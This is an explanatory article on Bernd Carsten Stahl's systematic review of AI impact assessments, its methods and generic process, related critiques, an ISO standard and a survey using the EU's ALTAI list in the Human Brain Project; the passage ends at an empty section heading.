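# Bernd Carsten Stahl's work on AI impact assessments

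## What an AI impact assessment is and how the review found 38 of them

An AI impact assessment (AI-IA) is a structured procedure for identifying and responding to the effects an AI system may have on people and society. Typically, an organisation that plans to build, buy or use a system answers a set of questions about whom the system will affect, what could go wrong, and what the organisation will do about it. From about 2018, universities, regulators, companies and campaigning groups published dozens of these procedures, under various names and with no agreed template.

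Bernd Carsten Stahl led the first systematic comparison of AI impact assessments. He is Professor of Critical Research in Technology at the University of Nottingham, which he joined in October 2022 after about two decades at De Montfort University in Leicester, according to the University of Nottingham's *Bernd Stahl* page. According to his profile at The Conversation, he previously coordinated SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and big data, and was ethics director of the Human Brain Project, a large European programme of brain research.

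The comparison grew out of both projects. Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) acknowledge funding from each in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, and SHERPA's page in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists a version of the review among the project's deliverables (*Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)*). The team wanted to learn how to design an AI impact assessment that deals with ethical and human rights concerns, so it set out to extract good practice and minimum requirements from existing assessments.

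On the web page where it asked the public for examples of impact assessments, SHERPA already recommended that someone establish a baseline for them. *D4.3 SHERPA final recommendations* (Santiago and Stahl, 2021) set out the project's proposals in May 2021, while the search for documents was still running. The team therefore had a reason to look for common ground, which makes it worth examining how they chose and read their sources. This is hardly a charge of bias, since they also report plenty of disagreement among the documents.

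### What sets an AI-IA apart from older assessments

Stahl and colleagues take their general definition of an impact assessment from the International Association for Impact Assessment. The association defines it as a structured "process for considering the implications, for people and their environment, of proposed actions" that takes place "while there is still an opportunity to modify (or even, if appropriate, abandon)" them. The timing is important because even a thorough and useful inquiry into a system that has already harmed people comes too late for anyone to drop the plan.

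The review's own example comes from the British health service. In work that became the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 experts to develop an assessment process for a proposed National Medical Imaging Platform. The platform would collect patient data from the National Health Service and open it to academic and commercial researchers. Because it was still a proposal, questions about who would be accountable for it and who would profit could in principle still change its terms. The Institute adds that such assessments do not completely solve the problem of accountability.

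Other fields have long used impact assessments. Planners assess the environmental effects of construction projects, companies assess how their operations affect human rights, and organisations that handle personal information assess the effects on privacy. Stahl and colleagues see AI-IAs as different because they are specific to a technology. An AI-IA can cover any effect that AI has on people, including effects on their environment, rights or privacy, whereas an environmental assessment covers one kind of effect, whatever causes it.

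An AI impact assessment (AI-IA) most closely resembles a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU data protection law requires for risky processing of personal data. The two overlap so much that the UK's data protection regulator suggested combining them. Unlike DPIAs, however, AI-IAs were rarely compulsory when the review team collected them. They can also cover systems that don't use personal data. For example, if software that steers warehouse robots processes no personal data, it doesn't require a DPIA, but an AI-IA could still examine how it affects workers' safety and jobs.

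An impact assessment specific to AI needs a definition of AI, and the authors admit that none is universally accepted. If the definition included every algorithm, most of what programmers produce would need an AI-IA. A definition limited to certain uses of deep learning, the method behind most current systems, might miss future kinds of AI. The existing documents also use different terms, including "intelligent systems", "algorithmic systems" and "automated decision systems".

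AI impact assessments still fit awkwardly with related kinds of assessment. In May 2025, the international standards body ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published guidance on AI system impact assessment, with a separate annex on aligning the procedure with other assessments (ISO, 2025).

### Where the authors drew the line

Stahl and colleagues sort impact assessments into three tiers by their relevance to AI. The broadest tier contains general assessments that might have some bearing on AI, such as those for the environment or human rights. The second contains assessments of a single issue that AI often raises, such as privacy, or of the ethics of technology in general. The third and most relevant tier is what they call "AI-IA proper", and they analysed only documents from this tier. They also required practical guidance, such as a process, scoring criteria or a link to a decision,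 so they excluded papers that only discussed AI-IAs.

This is clear enough on paper, and the authors say themselves that the tiers are really a continuum. Some of their decisions show how much judgement was involved:

| Document | Subject | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021 | Ethical concerns during system design | Excluded as too broad |
| CEN/CENELEC CWA 17145 | Ethics assessment for research and innovation | Excluded as too broad |
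| IEEE 7010-2020 | Effects of autonomous and intelligent systems on well-being | Analysed |
| "Datasheets for Datasets" | Documentation of datasets | Analysed |
| UK Data Ethics Framework | Use of data in the public sector | Analysed |
| SIENNA methodology | Ethical assessment of emerging technologies | Analysed |

The two standards from the IEEE, a large engineers' association, fall on the sides one would expect. "Datasheets for Datasets", by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is harder to place. It proposes that whoever creates a dataset should answer a list of questions about how it came about and what it is fit for. Some of the answers may well expose a risk to people, but the scheme documents a dataset, which may exist long before anyone plans a particular AI system. The paper easily meets the requirement of practical guidance, but it is much less obvious that it meets the other requirement,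 clear evidence that it was intended as an AI-IA. The UK framework raises a similar doubt, and the review describes it as a document on a closely related question that other readers might have left out.

The last row of the table seems inconsistent with the second. SIENNA was another research project on the ethics of new technology, and its methodology covers emerging technologies in general. That looks about as broad as the European document on research and innovation, which the team rejected. Philip Jansen and Rowena Rodrigues co-wrote both the review and the SIENNA report. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field where the people who review assessments also write them, but it does mean that which documents the team included depended partly on what it knew and thought useful.

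### From 181 documents to 38

No database collects impact assessments, and many exist only on the website of the organisation that wrote them, so the team used several search methods at once.

Between January and June 2021, Stahl and his co-authors searched four academic databases for papers that combined "impact assessment" with "artificial intelligence" or, in three of the four, with words beginning "algorithm". They wanted only recent work because, they argued, the current generation of AI became socially relevant after 2015. The searches returned 17 hits in Web of Science, 16 in IEEE Xplore, 82 in Scopus and 7 in the ACM Digital Library. The article reports that 122 documents remained after duplicates were removed, but the four hit counts already add up to 122. In the same table, the Web of Science search string misspells "algorithm*" as "alogrithm*" all three times, while the IEEE Xplore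 and Scopus strings spell it correctly.

The databases were in any case poorly suited to finding these documents. The ACM query, as printed, required both "impact assessment" and "artificial intelligence" in the title and again in the keywords. It could not have found Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues' framework for internal audits of algorithms, which the team later analysed, even though that paper appeared at an ACM conference.

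The review therefore relied heavily on other sources. The researchers ran the same terms through Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, checked the top 50 hits from each by hand, and followed up references. They also wrote directly to 242 organisations they knew to be active in AI and posted a request on eight mailing lists, pointing everyone to a web page where they listed the assessments found so far and asked for more. When collection closed on 9 September 2021, they had 181 different documents, 122 from the databases and 59 from the web searches, references and correspondence. The search terms were in English, which will have made assessments in other languages harder to find.

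The authors then excluded about three quarters of the 181. Most of these either used AI as a tool within another kind of assessment, such as an environmental one, or discussed AI-IAs without explaining how to do one. That left 43, and the authors removed another five after closer reading. Of the remaining 38, 16 came from academic institutions, 9 from public bodies including regulators, 5 from civil society organisations, 5 from companies or industry bodies, and 3 from standards or professional bodies, although the authors warn that many documents fit more than one category. The documents include peer-reviewed articles, blog posts, online questionnaires and spreadsheets.

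Whoever searched a source made the initial decision about which of its documents to include, and the group discussed only the unclear cases. If they could not agree unanimously, the document stayed in. This rule probably explains some of the odder documents in the sample, but it is defensible for a review meant to map a young field, where wrongly excluding a document does more damage than including a marginal one. The article gives agreement figures for the next step, coding, but none for the decisions about what to include.

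### Coding the 38

To compare such different documents, the authors used thematic analysis, a standard method in qualitative research in which a coder labels each passage that bears on a topic. In NVivo, their software, a label is called a "node" and each labelled passage a "reference". The authors began with eight main nodes, including purpose, scope and timeframe, and added narrower ones as they went along, such as "human rights" and "safety" under the main node for issues. They ended with 44 nodes and 3,975 references, or roughly 105 references per document.

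The totals mean little if two people label the same text differently, so the team ran a pilot on two prominent documents: a framework for public agencies from the AI Now Institute in New York and the EU expert group's assessment list. They compared the lead coder's labels with those of other members, one pair at a time. Agreement, measured by kappa coefficients, ranged from 0.648 to 0.792.

Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters because most labels do not apply to most passages, and two coders who label almost nothing will agree almost everywhere. Suppose each coder applies a certain label to a fifth of the passages. If they did so at random, both would use it on 4% of passages and neither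 would use it on 64%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Stahl and colleagues follow the NVivo manual, which rates values from 0.40 to 0.75 as fair to good and higher values as excellent, and their own values fall on both sides of 0.75.

This is respectable agreement, but it was measured on only two documents. The authors then divided the sample among themselves for coding. They met every two weeks and kept revising the narrower nodes, so the pilot figures cannot cover any label they introduced later. Agreement may also differ between a short blog post and a fully worked-out assessment list.

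The review's design affects what one can conclude from the counts. The authors fixed the eight main nodes in advance, based on what they thought an impact assessment would plausibly contain. They were prepared to change the nodes but report that they never needed to. Still, readers who look for a purpose, a scope and a process in 38 documents will tend to find them, so some of the similarity between the documents must come from the choice of nodes. The similarity in process also comes from the selection, since a document without a recognisable process could not enter the sample.

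The other feature is length. Coders labelled every occurrence of an idea, so a long report that mentions privacy on every page adds far more to the total for privacy than a brief checklist does. A few organisations also count more than once. The assessments cited in the findings include a report and a blog post by the AI Now Institute, and two items from the consultancy PwC. The authors acknowledge the effect of length but accept it in order to show what the literature as a whole emphasises, and they avoid strong statistical claims.

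They believe that they found all, or at least the most relevant, AI-IAs available at the time, but say that they cannot prove it and concede that others could draw the boundary elsewhere. They argue that adding or removing some documents would be unlikely to change the findings fundamentally. This is believable for the broad description, because it would take many new documents to overturn the observation that these assessments usually revolve around a list of questions. It is less convincing for more detailed findings. A statement about what companies put in their assessments, for example, would rest on five documents.

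## What the 38 assessments contain and the process drawn from them

Stahl and colleagues' typology gives eight dimensions for comparing the 38 assessments, rather than sorting them into named classes. The dimensions are purpose, scope, issues, organisational context, timeframe, process and methods, transparency, and challenges. This approach suits the material because documents that agree on one dimension often differ on another. For example, the AI Now Institute and ECP, a Dutch platform of companies and public bodies, both call for an assessment before anyone uses a system. But AI Now's would be compulsory and open to challenge in court, while ECP's is voluntary.

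### Purpose and scope

Most of the documents state a purpose, usually in terms of benefits. Some are improvements to the AI system, such as less bias or a better fit with its users. Others are benefits to the organisation (better oversight, legal compliance, a competitive advantage), the individuals affected, or society. The IEEE 7010 standard focuses on human well-being.

These purposes can conflict. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), the AI Now framework, is meant to help communities decide where, "or if", a public agency may use an automated system. ECP's *Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* (2018) is meant more to help the organisation protect its reputation and investments. If a system threatens people's rights but will never harm its owner's interests, only the first purpose gives the owner a reason to act. Stahl and colleagues recognise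 this problem, but found that an organisation's choice of method doesn't reveal its motive.

The documents set their scope by technology, by field of application (often health care, policing or education) or by particular uses such as facial recognition. Their definitions of AI also differ. Reisman and colleagues let each agency choose its own definition but require the agency to publish it, even if the agency believes it has no such systems. The public can then object if the definition leaves out, say, software that predicts where crime will occur. ECP adopts a definition from the IEEE but makes little use of it, arguing that much older and simpler computer systems already raise ethical questions.

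### Issues

Human rights are the most frequent issue. The article lists the documents that raise each issue, and counting them gives a rough ranking:

| Issue | Documents cited |
|---|---|
| Human or fundamental rights | 21 |
| Ethics, mainly bias, fairness and misuse of personal data | 17 |
| Data protection and privacy | 14 |
| Security of the AI system | 9 |
| Safety of people | 7 |
| Environment | 3 |
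| Work and employment | 2 |

The order of the top rows depends partly on how the coders separated the categories. Discrimination is both an ethical problem and a violation of rights, and misuse of personal data could go in any of the first three rows. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too wide to explain in this way. IEEE 7010 is one of only three documents cited on the environment. ECP deliberately leaves out jobs because its assessment covers the use of AI within an organisation, and it refers readers elsewhere for the effects of automation on employment.

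### Who assesses, and when

The documents generally make the organisation that uses an AI system responsible for assessing it. The assessors may be an internal team, an outside body or both, and some documents warn that an internal team has a conflict of interest. ECP insists that the user take responsibility because it does not want the manufacturer to set the ethical rules, though the manufacturer must still handle matters such as data integrity. Reisman and colleagues would have the agency carry out a self-assessment first, then give outside researchers access once the system is running. They would also require vendors to waive trade secrecy for information about testing and about unequal effects on different groups.

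The assessments largely agree that an organisation developing AI should start its assessment at the beginning of the project, while changes are still easy to make, and that an organisation buying AI should assess it before deployment and preferably before purchase. Reisman and colleagues extend this to systems that an agency doesn't buy. Palantir gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, and the arrangement was therefore less visible to the city council than an ordinary contract would have been.

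The documents also consistently recommend more than one assessment. Canada's tool calls for one at the start of a project and another before the system goes into production. Reisman and colleagues suggest a new assessment every two years, with only a light update if little has changed.

The assessments give much less guidance on when the effects themselves will appear. Only one of the 38, the Z-Inspection process by Roberto Zicari and colleagues, separates short-, medium- and long-term risks. This is a serious gap, because a team that asks about "risks" in general will probably think of the immediate ones. A biased recruitment tool, for example, may turn away good applicants in its first week, but it could take years before anyone notices that the recruiters have lost the habit of judging for themselves.

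### Questions, scores and publicity

Most assessments center on a questionnaire or checklist. ECP's roadmap has eight steps and opens with seven screening questions, such as whether the AI acts with a high degree of autonomy or in a complex environment. A self-driving truck, for example, is less risky in a closed container terminal than on a public road. If the answer to one question is "yes", an assessment is a good idea, and if several are, it is highly advisable. The remaining steps cover the application, its benefits, its ethical and legal basis, its reliability and safety, the weighing of these considerations, documentation and periodic review.

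Some assessments turn the answers into a score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which is mandatory under the country's rules on automated decisions, has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. An earlier version of the government's page listed 51 and 34. The World Privacy Forum (2024) explains that each answer earns points, and that more points mean a higher risk level and stricter requirements. It also warns that misreading such scores can create new risks, especially if the tool comes with little guidance. Stahl and colleagues likewise call grading highly subjective.

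Many of the documents involve stakeholders, but they give them very different amounts of power. ECP recommends talking to end users and their representatives at every step, mainly to test the organisation's assumptions and win support for the results. In the AI Now framework, the public can comment on the agency's disclosures and then challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or a court, which might stop the system. A survey can reasonably count both as "stakeholder involvement", but doing so hides this difference in power, which is perhaps the most important one between them.

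The findings on transparency are harder to use. Stahl and colleagues had expected the documents to explain how open the *assessment* should be, but most of what they report concerns the openness of the *AI system*, such as whether people can find out how it reached a decision. Citing AI Now, they also mistakenly write that companies could have to disclose the purpose and reach of each automated decision system, whereas Reisman and colleagues, in the AI Now report, propose that duty for public agencies.

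The team also looked for sanctions against organisations that fail to carry out an assessment, and found few. Most of the documents rely on the promised benefits to persuade organisations to do one. AI Now's challenge procedure is an exception, since an agency that hides a system or assesses it badly could lose the right to use it. ECP states that no law requires its assessment.

Under challenges, the documents mention several difficulties that a questionnaire cannot remove. AI systems change as they take in new data, but traditional impact assessments usually assume that the thing being assessed stays the same. General-purpose technology has uses its makers cannot foresee. Treating one group fairly may disadvantage another, and a procedure thorough enough to address all these problems may be too burdensome to finish.

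### The generic process

From this material, Stahl and colleagues distil a process for someone who is responsible for an AI system in an organisation:

1. **Plan and owners.** A plan to develop or use AI triggers the assessment. The organisation names an owner for the system and an owner for the assessment, who sets down the system's purpose, technical features and intended benefits.
2. **Social impact.** The assessment owner asks whether the system is likely to affect society. If it merely speeds up an existing process without new social consequences, the assessment can end here.
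3. **Stakeholders.** The owner identifies the groups affected and finds representatives who can legitimately speak for them. The organisation should consult these people at every later step.
4. **Existing templates.** The owner checks whether a suitable assessment already exists, which could save much of the work that follows.
5. **Issues and metrics.** The team lists possible problems, from rights violations to environmental damage, and decides how to measure each one.
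6. **Existing procedures.** The organisation ties the assessment to its risk management, due diligence and other impact assessments.
7. **Data collection.** The team gathers evidence on the chosen metrics and keeps logs.
8. **Mitigation and action plan.** The organisation decides how to respond to what it has found.
9. **Publication.** It decides how much to make public and publishes that part.
10. **Monitoring.** New technology, new law or unexpected consequences trigger another round, until the organisation retires the system.

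The authors stress that users may skip, add or reorder steps. They also suggest that regulators and critics use the process to judge what an organisation has done.

The process is only partly an ex-ante assessment, meaning one made before a system is built or used. The data in step 7 are supposed to show the system's actual consequences, and the authors expect that detailed responses will often have to wait until these are clearer. By then the organisation may be reluctant to drop the system. The process, as the authors describe it, also moves from data to mitigation and an action plan without requiring anyone to decide whether the project goes ahead. This is an odd omission, since the point of assessing early is that the plan can still be abandoned. ECP's roadmap does include such a decision, and Reisman and colleagues want the public to have its say before the agency makes one.

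Finding a template (step 4) is difficult. Stahl and colleagues worry that 38 competing assessments, with more on the way, leave users unsure which to choose. Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024), in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, have since proposed criteria for evaluating the assessment processes that organisations use.

### The process applied to parole forecasts

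Stahl and colleagues cite a study by the criminologist and statistician Richard Berk, published as an article in 2017, to show that an impact can be defined precisely. The working paper behind it, *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016), evaluates software that Pennsylvania's parole board began to use in 2012. The software forecast whether each prisoner would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for a nonviolent crime, or not arrested, and rated the forecast's reliability as low, medium or high. Berk's study predates the generic process by several years, but the case shows what the steps of that process would involve.

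The **plan** began after parolees killed two police officers in 2008. The governor ordered a review of the parole system, and federal money for better risk assessment followed. The **social impact** is obvious. The next steps are hypothetical because Berk's paper is not about them. The **stakeholders** would include prisoners, their families, victims and board members, and a legal aid group might speak for the prisoners. No **template** existed when development began in 2010, but today the assessment owner could start from AI Now's framework, which includes suggested wording for tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

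For **issues and metrics**, Berk asks whether the forecasts changed the proportion of prisoners the board released, changed which kinds of prisoners it released, or affected arrests after release. All three can be measured, but they leave out most of what the 38 assessments cover. Berk reports no results by race, for example, and doesn't ask whether prisoners could understand or contest a forecast. For **existing procedures**, the board already had several risk tools and used the forecasts to supplement them.

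Data collection is the study's strongest part. Between July and December 2012, some forecasts arrived too late for the hearing, mostly for administrative reasons. Berk could therefore compare cases in which the board had a forecast with cases in which it did not, almost as if they had been assigned at random. The two groups matched well on most characteristics, but 54% of prisoners with forecasts were flagged for a violent offence, against 34% of those without, because the board gave such cases priority. Berk calls this a clear violation of random assignment and reports results for flagged and unflagged prisoners separately. Stahl and colleagues call the assumption of randomness plausible and don't mention the violation.

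Among prisoners at their first parole hearing, the board released 62% without forecasts and 58% with them. Berk considers the difference too small to matter, although with 14,283 cases it is statistically significant.

To find out whether the *kinds* of prisoners changed, Berk built a statistical model of the decisions the board made with forecasts and applied it to 5,153 prisoners whose forecasts had come too late. The model predicted that the board would have refused 17% of those it had released and released 48% of those it had refused. Models of this kind classified only about 70% of the board's decisions correctly, so some of the apparent reversals must be the model's mistakes. Berk warns against taking the percentages literally and concludes only that a substantial number of decisions might have gone the other way.

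The third question required a different method, since the board's gradual start offered too little evidence on later arrests. Berk compared 10,381 people released before and after the forecasts became generally available, with a follow-up of two years. For each type of arrest, the model was

log(probability of arrest ÷ probability of no arrest) = β₀ + β₁ × threshold + β₂ × date,

where "threshold" is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The date term absorbs any steady trend, so β₁ captures the jump at the threshold, and raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the factor by which the odds changed. For arrests under parole supervision, the factor was 0.81 for nonviolent crimes and 0.66 for violent ones. Just before the change, the odds were about 0.48 and 0.05. In terms of people, then, nonviolent arrests fell from roughly 31% of those released to 27%, and violent arrests from about 3.3% to 2.3%.

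This is a worthwhile improvement if the forecasts caused it. Berk admits that the drop may look too good to be true, given how little the board's overall pattern of releases had changed. Other simultaneous changes in parole practice could have contributed, though Berk knew of none. The result held when Berk moved the threshold date. With more flexible time trends, the estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant, which Berk attributes to the overlap between the trend and the threshold.

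All of this evidence comes from after deployment, so an ex-ante assessment cannot supply it. The board could have had only a projection in advance. According to Berk, 58% of people released at a first hearing were arrested within two years, and tests on past data suggested that the rate would be 27% if the board released only people who were forecast not to be arrested. Berk puts the actual decline at roughly half of what was projected, which seems generous. Total arrests under supervision fell from about 35% to 30%, or by a seventh, while the projection implied a cut of more than half. The starting rates differ too much for a proper comparison, but anyone who had approved the software based on the projection would have expected far too much, because the board never intended to follow the forecasts blindly.

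An early assessment could still have improved the later measurement. Berk's comparison group existed only because of delays, which the paper describes as disappointing for the operation. A team that had chosen its metrics beforehand could have deliberately introduced the forecasts in random order.

The last steps are again mostly hypothetical. For **mitigation**, the board might tell its members to disregard forecasts of low reliability, which they seem to have done anyway. For **publication**, Berk's paper is public and a fuller report was available on request. **Monitoring** would have to continue because, as Berk notes, changes in the board's membership and the mix of prisoners can shift the results.

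### What ISO has since standardised

ISO/IEC 42005, the international guidance published in May 2025, covers many of the same topics. Its table of contents lists a process that includes allocating responsibilities, integration with other management processes, scope, timing, analysis, reporting, and monitoring and review. ISO recommends assessments throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after it reaches the market. This overlap doesn't prove that the drafters used the 2023 review, since both documents could be based on the same earlier assessments.

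The standard usefully adds a section on approval, which the generic process lacks, and another on thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. It requires the documentation to cover system failures and foreseeable misuse as well as ordinary benefits and harms. Its introduction also names environmental harm and job losses, two concerns about AI that few of the 38 documents addressed.

The final draft that ISO (2025) circulated in January gives more detail on two of the steps. ISO suggests that an organisation might use a shorter assessment, instead of a single question about social impact, to decide which systems need a full one. It also lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, such as changes in the data, the users or the law, and asks organisations to reassess before they make the change, whereas the generic process mostly reacts to events.

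The draft is weaker on stakeholders. Its examples of people who could contribute to an assessment are mostly the organisation's own staff, such as researchers, marketers and lawyers, along with labour representatives. Stahl and colleagues ask for legitimate representatives of every affected group, including vulnerable communities. The published standard does have a section for describing directly affected parties, which is much easier than consulting them.

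## Assessment as a prompt for reflection, and the test of the EU's list

Stahl and colleagues doubt that any assessment can reliably find out what an AI system will do to people, although the generic process looks like a method for doing so. They propose a different aim. They start from the claim that AI is not a single technology with fixed effects. An AI system includes software, the people who build and use it, the organisations they work for, and the rules they work under. These parts affect one another, and each system is part of larger ones. Stahl and colleagues therefore speak of AI "ecosystems", a metaphor they take from innovation studies.

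Systems connected in this way are hard to predict. When one part responds to a change, it alters the conditions for all the others, so nobody can trace a design choice directly to its consequences. The authors conclude that an assessment should prompt people to think about how to reach "acceptable, desirable and sustainable outcomes", and that precise prediction matters less. Thinking alone does not solve a problem, so the assessment also has to inform other measures, such as laws, standards, certification and professional guidance.

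In their example, an invented Organisation A plans to introduce a machine learning system to help radiologists identify breast cancer. Organisation A partly owns Organisation C and competes with Organisation B in Market X, the market for radiological diagnostic systems. It is partly located in State Z, which regulates that market on its territory. The published example ends there, but it is easy to continue with results that A's engineers could not have worked out from the software. If B releases a cheaper system, A may rush its own into use with less testing. If Z makes A liable for missed tumours, A may set the software to flag more doubtful scans, which would lead to more unnecessary biopsies for healthy women.

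This makes the unpredictability believable for only some effects. Organisation A can test on old scans how many tumours the software misses, and that forecast is useful even if nobody knows what B will do. Elsewhere, Stahl and his co-author Tonii Leach accept that some consequences are predictable enough to act on, though it is hard to say how accurate a prediction has to be.

Prediction and reflection also overlap more than the argument implies. A team that discusses whether radiologists will rely too heavily on the software is making a rough forecast, and it needs some idea of how likely that is before it spends money on preventing it. The argument is more convincing as a warning against treating a completed assessment as proof that a system is safe.

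### Objections to assessment as such

If an assessment is mainly meant to make an organisation reflect, the organisation can easily claim to have done so, because it runs the assessment and decides what to publish about it. Stahl and colleagues raise this danger themselves and call it "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to avoid regulation and deflect scrutiny. They point out that many of the 38 assessments call for openness and stakeholder involvement, which make it harder for vested interests to dominate. But they admit that this may not be enough, and that independent or even governmental oversight may be necessary.

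Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that an assessment creates accountability only if the organisation submits it to a "forum", meaning a body that can order changes to the system or a remedy for harm. A company that commissions a study of its own effects on human rights, and then chooses which findings to act on, acts as its own forum. They worry that such companies will gradually define for themselves what the law requires, until an assessment shows little more than that someone carried it out.

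One case that Metcalf and colleagues discuss is a human rights assessment of Facebook's role in the conflict in Myanmar, which a consultancy carried out with the company in 2018. Some 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh, but they say the consultancy identified effects on security, privacy and freedom of expression without mentioning the refugee crisis in its report. Facebook removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military, partly because of public pressure, but it had no outside forum to answer to and faced no firm consequences. This is an extreme case, and the assessment came after the harm, so it doesn't show what an early one would have achieved.

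The missing refugees also illustrate the distinction Metcalf and colleagues draw between an "impact" and a "harm". An impact is a measurable stand-in for a harm, and sometimes a poor one. An environmental assessment, for example, measures the pollution in a river rather than the illness of someone who drinks from it. For Organisation A, the share of missed tumours would be an impact, and the harm would be a woman learning of her cancer a year late. The distinction partly supports Stahl, since an open discussion may bring up harms that no metric covers. Metcalf and colleagues would still want somebody outside the organisation to judge the result.

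In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2021) separates two purposes of assessment: making developers consider social effects early, and creating a record of their decisions that regulators and the public can use later. Selbst expects the first to work only in organisations that feel a social obligation, because the others will do what compliance requires and protect themselves from liability. The record is useful whatever the organisation's motive. This is a difficulty for Stahl's approach, which centres on reflection, because reflection depends more on goodwill than the record does.

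A toolkit for assessing how large online platforms affect fundamental rights provides a little evidence for this worry. In *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), the persona of a platform's compliance team played down infringements of every right except freedom of expression, and it played down infringements of consumer protection the most. But the persona was not a real compliance team, and only four experts took part in the first test workshop.

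An organisation could reflect, find a serious risk, proceed anyway, and still have completed its assessment. Reflection alone is therefore too weak a goal to hold anyone accountable. Stahl could accept this, because his argument leaves accountability to the other measures in the ecosystem. But that answer depends on those measures working, and few of the 38 assessments came with any sanction.

Most of the 38 documents begin with the benefits of AI and present assessment as a way to keep those benefits while managing the risks. Stahl and colleagues point out that the world might be better off without some applications, and that a tool for addressing the downsides may displace debate about which technologies people want at all.

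They do not reply directly. An organisation can always drop its plan, but one that already has a budget and a supplier is unlikely to have that debate. Selbst sees assessment as a useful step toward better regulation, but thinks that especially dangerous uses such as facial recognition may need tougher rules immediately. Reformers may also get only one chance to legislate, in which case a stopgap would be a mistake. But without the information that assessments produce, lawmakers would be partly guessing.

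Finally, the benefits may be impossible to measure. An organisation can count the hours its staff spend on an assessment, but not any harms it prevented, some of which might not have appeared for 20 years. Some of the drawbacks are also hard to measure, such as the loss of useful products that developers give up out of caution. Stahl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows whether assessments have the benefits claimed for them, and they call for research. Researchers can more easily test smaller claims, such as whether an assessment fits the work people do and whether it helps them notice more problems.

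### The EU's list in the Human Brain Project

Stahl and Leach had a chance to test the fit in the Human Brain Project, which had more than 100 partners and over €400 million in EU funding. In January 2021, ethics reviewers required the project to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness and pointed to the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). This self-assessment questionnaire, which the European Commission's expert group on AI had published in 2020, divides seven requirements, such as human oversight, privacy and fairness, into detailed questions. As far as Stahl and Leach knew, nobody had yet studied how an AI impact assessment was used outside the setting where its authors developed it.

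The project had 114 tasks, and its members did not agree on which involved AI. Stahl and Leach therefore turned ALTAI into an online survey, sent it to the managers of all nine work packages on 15 October 2021, and closed it on 12 November. They heard from 129 people working on 97 tasks, and analysed the 115 responses for which they later obtained consent.

Of these 115 people, 75 said they did not work with AI, which ended the survey for them. Another 26 worked with AI but did not consider their system "significant", which meant designed to interact with people in a way that may affect them or society. That left 14. The other 101 never reached the ethical questions because of how they interpreted two loosely defined terms.

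The remaining 14 answered as follows:

| Could the system have this effect or feature? | Yes |
|---|---|
| Damage to safety through faults, attacks or misuse | 8 |
| Negative consequences from low accuracy | 8 |
| Negative consequences from low reliability | 7 |
| Malicious or inappropriate use | 6 |
| Effects on human work | 6 |
| Effects on human agency or autonomy | 4 |
| Training data that may be biased or lack diversity | 4 |
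| Biased or discriminatory outcomes | 3 |
| Harm to the environment | 3 |
| Harm to society or democracy | 3 |
| Effects on privacy, personal integrity or data protection | 2 |
| Use of subliminal techniques | 2 |

The written explanations are more informative than the numbers. On safety, one respondent described checks against other analyses and peer review, but added that the risks were no different from those of any inaccurate data analysis in medicine. On misuse, one wrote that "literally anything" can serve malicious purposes and that public science cannot prevent this. Another relied on signed user agreements, which make misuse easier to trace but don't stop it. On privacy, those who trained their systems on personal data said they complied with data protection law.

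One respondent attributed bias to the regions the data came from and saw no issue of discrimination. Another said that fully diverse data were not always feasible for patient groups such as people with epilepsy.

Respondents repeatedly left the problem for later, writing that effects would depend on the application, that the clinician would make the final decision, or that the developers could deal with accessibility when the product was closer to market. There were exceptions. One respondent, whose software might eventually control a robot arm, planned a shutdown mechanism in case the arm moved out of bounds.

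These answers are partly true, because a researcher who trains a network on synthetic data can't know who will eventually use it. But everyone else who works on the system can say the same, and it then reaches a clinician whom its designers were counting on to catch its mistakes. The ecosystem argument has a similar weakness, since it also relies on somebody else to deal with whatever the assessment leaves unresolved.

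Although the Human Brain Project had run an ethics programme from the start, four of the 14 said that no ethical mechanisms supported the development of their system. One of them explained that training a neural network raised no ethical concerns.

Stahl and Leach conclude that researchers were unsure whether the definition of AI covered their work, and that it is a mistake to treat AI as an ethical issue in itself. Discrimination is a problem whether or not the software that causes it counts as AI. They also found that ALTAI helps people identify issues but gives little guidance on remedies. For example, a researcher may add a feature that explains the system's decisions but not learn from ALTAI whether the explanation is good enough for its audience.

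Stahl and Leach describe two opposite reactions to the uncertainty of early research: worrying about an endless list of consequences, or ignoring them all. The answers they report lean heavily toward the second. They would still keep ALTAI, alongside other measures, as a way of making researchers more sensitive to such issues. The proposal is reasonable, but the survey does not show that ALTAI has this effect, because they did not compare respondents' views before and after they answered.

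Stahl and Leach also departed from ALTAI by questioning individuals, although it recommends multidisciplinary teams. They changed some questions and added others, including the one on subliminal techniques. They did not carry out the separate fundamental rights assessment that is supposed to come first, arguing that their long-standing ethics work had addressed the same issues. They acknowledge that 14 people are too few for statistical conclusions.

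They defend using individuals by arguing that other research projects will be tempted to do the same. They are probably right, but this choice makes the study better evidence about the shortcut than about ALTAI used as designed. The answers also went into a report that the project had to submit to the Commission, which may have made respondents reluctant to volunteer problems.

### Tests of whether assessments help

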